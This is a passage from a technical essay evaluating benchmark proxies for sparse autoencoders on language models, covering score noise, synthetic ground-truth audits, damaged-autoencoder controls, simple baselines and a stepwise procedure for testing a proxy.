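The last column shows how far apart the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must be before an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the difference isn't noise. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the threshold is about 3.93·s. For TPP with ten latents, the threshold is larger than the score itself.

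Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. By the paper's formula, it is about 2.3·s with three runs per autoencoder and 1.5·s with five. (The paper's text gives 1.6·s and 1.0·s, which don't follow from the formula.)

RAVEL's average varies far less from run to run than either of its two parts, whose standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018. The two parts must therefore move in opposite directions, presumably because the learned mask copies more latents in some runs than in others. The cause score alone would then mostly reflect how many latents the mask happened to copy.

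### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin next trained four autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored each repeatedly during training. TPP rose over training for all four when ten or fewer latents were removed, but fell for all four when 50 or more were removed. SCR with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders.

During training, the TPP score for the same autoencoder rises at one setting and falls at another, so TPP must be a poor measure of quality in at least one of them. This is true even though training may not improve recovery in a real network. Absorption, for example, reduces the number of active latents, so an autoencoder might develop more of it as it learns to be sparse.

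For the fourth property, Chanin divided the spread between the four autoencoders by the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL's average and 1.8 for automated interpretation. These autoencoders were deliberately very different, but researchers usually compare close variants, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka type from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated these variants. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's average.

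For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, each seed produced a different winner. This is fewer than the roughly 13 expected if winners were random. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 across the very different autoencoders but 0.08 across the close variants. A researcher who tries several scores on close variants will therefore often find one that ranks their preferred variant highest.

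### Thirty-five autoencoders of known quality

A score can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. To check the first property, Chanin used artificial activations from the SynthSAEBench generator, which has 16,384 known concepts. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, five types at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so Chanin treated the 4,096 most common concepts as the ones it could hold. The rarer concepts served as a negative control, since a proxy should not reward an autoencoder for concepts it cannot hold.

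The artificial tasks copy the real ones. In sparse probing, the classifier must detect whether a given concept, or a combination such as "concept 17 and concept 1,098", is active. In TPP, four concepts with the same parent replace four professions. The table gives the rank correlations between the task scores and the MCC, which here compares directions. The columns show results for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 in TPP and SCR.

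| Score and concepts tested | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts it could hold | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations it could hold | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single concepts too rare to hold | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, concepts it could hold | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, concepts too rare to hold | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, concepts it could hold | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

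Sparse probing behaves as a proxy should, since its score follows recovery for the concepts an autoencoder could hold and has little relation to it for the others. With ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the TPP score has no relation to recovery of the concepts it tests, and it correlates better when the concepts are too rare for an autoencoder to hold. With 100 or 500 latents, the TPP score does follow recovery, but at those settings it fell during training.

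SCR is harder to judge. Its 0.65 with ten latents removed is no worse than sparse probing's 0.49 with 16 latents. But with ten removed, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders outscored an oracle whose latents have exactly the true directions and are active at exactly the right times. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower.

A possible reason is that the number of removed latents is fixed. If a single latent of the oracle holds the unwanted concept, removing ten latents also removes nine that represent other real concepts, which the classifier may need. Removing 500 would do more damage. In an autoencoder that spreads the unwanted concept over many latents, more of the removals would be useful. If this explanation is right, SCR penalises the one-latent-per-concept structure that it should reward. Testing the oracle with one, two and five removals would show whether the explanation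 holds.

### Why probing saturates, and why MCC and F1 disagree

Sparse probing with 16 latents detected single concepts with more than 99 percent accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder, while the autoencoders' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier needs only a value that is higher when the concept is present. It can fit a threshold and combine several imperfect latents, so a latent may still be enough even if its direction is far from the concept's true direction.

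Once nearly every score is above 99 percent, the remaining differences are too small to rank autoencoders well. That is probably why the correlation is lower with 16 latents (0.49) than with four (0.76). The correlation rises to 0.87 for combinations of concepts, which are harder to detect and leave more room for improvement. When task scores are near their maximum, evaluators should make the task harder or allow fewer latents before concluding that two methods are equally good.

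The two measures of true quality, F1 and the MCC, also disagree with each other. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent with exactly the right direction is active on those 100 and on 100 others. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67, but it contributes a perfect score to the MCC. Chanin saw this in the trained autoencoders. As the average number of active latents rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily for four of the five types, while the MCC rose slightly or stayed level.

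Like MCC, sparse probing can give high scores to latents that are active too often, because its classifier can ignore weak activity. With 16 latents, the correlation between sparse probing scores and F1 on single concepts was −0.22. Chanin counts a proxy as successful if it correlates with either MCC or F1, which is reasonable for an audit but too lenient for some uses. For example, a nurse who reads "smokes" beside a patient's name needs the feature to be active for the right patients, so F1 matters more to her than the angle of the feature's direction.

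### How far the audit reaches

The correlations are imprecise. With 35 autoencoders, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.19 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.49, and from −0.36 to 0.31 for the correlation of −0.03. The true uncertainty is larger, because the autoencoders are five types at seven settings each and so are not independent. The audit used three sets of randomly generated tasks for the main comparison.

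Chanin also changed the generator, for instance by making every concept more or less common. Across these variants, SCR's correlation with the MCC at ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which the audit presents as proof that the score is fragile. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and random rankings of five items give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. The oracle's poor result and the reversal at higher settings are stronger evidence against SCR.

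Automated interpretation requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model, so the synthetic test could not include either. The training tests used only Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results from their generator carry over to real models because it reproduces known patterns, such as the Matryoshka type's good latents and poor reconstruction. That supports using the generator to reject a proxy, but a proxy that passes may still fail on a network whose concepts have a different structure.

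### Damaging an autoencoder on purpose

Some checks don't require known concepts. Chanin made two damaged copies of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One kept the original encoder, which determines when each latent is active, but had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had random weights, adjusted so that about as many latents were active as in the original.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
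|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder didn't change the first three scores, because they use only the latents' activity. A person could correctly label one of these latents "French" from the passages that activate it, increase its strength, and push the model towards an unrelated concept. So the most reliable proxy in the audit can't detect that every decoder direction is wrong.

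SCR and TPP can stand in for concept recovery. Chanin recommends avoiding both, which is sound advice for ranking autoencoders. RAVEL's average also detects the damage and is much less noisy. Reporting it with sae-probes covers both the encoder and the decoder.

The random copy's scores are a baseline for the others. It reached 0.744 on sparse probing, so other scores on that test should be compared with 0.744 rather than with the 0.5 expected from chance. On automated interpretation it scored 0.694, about what a judge would get by always answering "no", so the original's 0.790 is a modest result. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines, described earlier, serve the same purpose, but in those part of the autoencoder is trained.

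Another control is to train the autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. Karvonen and colleagues used a randomly initialised copy of Pythia 1B, a small language model. Autoencoders for the trained network did much better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretation, but those for the random network did better on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading this as a failure of TPP, because it measures changes in accuracy and the classifiers for the random network started from lower accuracy. That is fair, but it also makes TPP unsuitable for comparing autoencoders across networks.

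### Comparisons with simple baselines

Another way to justify features without knowing the true ones is to show that they help with a real task. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if the latents of a sparse autoencoder are a network's concepts, a classifier built on them should do well when data is scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled. They trained such classifiers on their 113 datasets, using Gemma 2 9B activations, and compared them with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations.

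To avoid choosing winners after the fact, they imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then looks at the test score. They ran this procedure with and without the autoencoder among the options. Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it didn't meaningfully improve scores when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. Validation scores can mislead when labels are wrong or test inputs are altered, so for those cases they compared the methods directly, and ordinary logistic regression again did better.

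One result depended on the strength of the baseline. The autoencoder's classifier beat the baseline methods on 2.2 percent of datasets when it used only the last token, and on 19.6 percent when it could use the whole text. The latter figure fell to 8.7 percent after Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline methods a good way to use the whole text too.

Their most useful example for judging recovery is a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent had learned the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room, a difference the original score did not measure. Another latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by responding to punctuation. This worked because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

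*AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) added a test of steering, in which a researcher changes a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. An LLM judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

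Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to these results by giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team also had its own negative results, which Chanin says echoed both findings on a safety-related detection task.

But features can be true and still score below a baseline. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on the activations has an advantage even when the latents are correct. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a network's true features might help only slightly with such tasks, and suggest repeating the test on networks with known features, such as those trained on board games. Until someone does, these comparisons are evidence of how useful the features are, but only weak evidence of whether they are true.

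### Wrong latents or wrong labels

The steering result also depended on how researchers labelled the latents. *AxBench* took its concepts from automatically written descriptions, so a poor description could make a good latent fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) instead matched latents of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They compared each latent's activity with each tag, kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of influence on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each latent.

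On several of the sites, steering with these latents came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of finetuning, but stayed below prompting. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the concept rating alone. So when the matching uses people's own labels, many latents cause the model to write about the concept they are named after.

The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the latents, because the LoRA figure comes from the original list of concepts and the new tags are simpler. Prompting also improved when it used the new tags. Selection contributed to the result too, since the chosen latents steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions, and 50 good matches are little evidence about the other latents in a dictionary of 131,000. The study does show that when a proxy scores a latent and its label together, an evaluator can't tell from the score which of the two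 is at fault.

### Discovering concepts and using known ones

Peng and colleagues draw a different lesson from the negative results. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher wants to discover the concept, as in "Which properties of a headline attract clicks?" In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept first, and many other methods can then find or use it.

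Their main example is a hypothesis-generation method developed by Movva, a co-author of the position paper, and colleagues. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and raters found them more helpful.

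An unreliable latent does less harm here than in detection. Once the concept has a name, people or an LLM can annotate the headlines for it and test the hypothesis without the latent. Even if the latent misses a third of the relevant headlines, the annotations will include them.

This argument fits interactive feature discovery well, since its users also start without a list of concepts. But a significant hypothesis is still a downstream result, and in the hospital "has a cough" would easily pass a significance test.

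Discovery methods also need to be compared with strong baselines. In Arnaudo and colleagues' study of online debates, features that an LLM invented without reading any data predicted persuasion about as well as those discovered from the data. Peng and colleagues concede that autoencoders may still prove useful for known concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest they may. The distinction between discovering concepts and using known ones therefore helps in choosing an evaluation task, but the evaluation is still necessary.

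### A procedure for testing a proxy

The following steps apply to label accuracy in a hospital as well as to scores for autoencoders.

1. **Choose the measure of recovery.** Decide whether the proxy should stand in for concept recall, F1 or the MCC, since a proxy can follow one and not another. Base the choice on what people will do with the features.

2. **Build feature sets of known quality.** For table data, simulate labels from known concepts, then make sets with missing concepts, correlated stand-ins, mixtures and duplicates. For activations, train several types of autoencoder at several sparsity levels on a synthetic generator. Include every kind of failure the real method might have. If the sets differ only in how many label-relevant concepts they lack, label accuracy will seem an excellent proxy, and the test will miss its blindness to mixtures. Aim for at least 30 sets. With ten,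 a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.19 to 0.86.

3. **Add an oracle and damaged controls.** The oracle should score at least as high as every other set, allowing for noise, and random features show where the scale starts. For features that people will manipulate, add a control with the right activity and the wrong directions. Reject a proxy that ranks the oracle below imperfect sets, however good its correlation.

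4. **Compute rank correlations without the controls.** An oracle and a few useless sets are easy to place and can raise the figure. In Chanin's data, including them raised TPP's correlation with the MCC at ten latents from −0.03 to 0.18. Repeat the calculation for each kind of failure and each plausible setting, and look for changes of sign.

5. **Measure the noise.** Score one feature set at least five times with different seeds. Then retrain the method, or repeat the session with different users and seed concepts, because this variation is often larger. Use the larger standard deviation for s in the formula above. If s is 0.02 and each method has three runs, differences below about 0.045 are not reliable.

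6. **Fix the smallest difference worth reporting.** It should exceed the noise and also correspond to a meaningful change in recovery. Suppose that on the sets of known quality, a gain of 0.01 in the proxy usually goes with one more true concept in 50. A gain of 0.02 may then be statistically reliable and still too small to matter to a user. Write the threshold down before comparing methods.

7. **Repeat the controls on the real data.** The true concepts are unknown there, but random features, shuffled directions and a strong simple baseline are still available. If the real scores cluster near the ceiling or near the random control, the correlation from the synthetic test no longer applies. When two methods differ by less than the threshold, report a tie.
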